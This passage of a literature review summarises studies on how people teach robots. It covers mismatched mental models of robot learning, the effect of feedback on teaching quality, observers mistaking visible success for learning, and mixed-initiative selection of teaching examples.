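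*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) found a similar pattern when people misunderstood how a robot learns. In an online study, 150 people taught a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time, and wrote down what each example was meant to teach. The robot learned only from the tokens, so someone who meant to teach different shapes and colours, but showed only two shapes, taught it only about colours.

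People who were told whether the robot had learned what they intended taught it 81% of the maximum, compared with 73% for those told whether it had learned anything and 68% for those given no feedback. The difference between the first two groups is borderline and would not be significant in a two-sided test. The first group felt no more certain that their idea of how the robot learned was correct, rating their certainty at 2.06 out of 5, compared with 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups.

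People may find this hard because they judge learning by what they can see. *Grounding Insight* (2026) re-examined the 816 comments in the study by Hilpert and colleagues and found that observers tended to equate visible success with learning. When the robot made an error on its third attempt, one observer thought its knowledge had vanished.

The reverse also happens. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026), a review of 20 papers, describes some experiments in which the robot was not learning, but its scripted gaze and responses made it look as if it were. Teachers exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it, but this had no effect on what it did later.

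The person and the robot could also both choose examples. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, analysed this approach mathematically for programs that learn to sort items into categories. It worked better than having only the person or only the program choose, however good the person was at teaching. For a robot learning preferences, the person could start with a few informative pairs, and the robot could then ask about whatever the person had overlooked. Neither Mirenzi and Admoni nor Callaghan and colleagues tested this combined approach.
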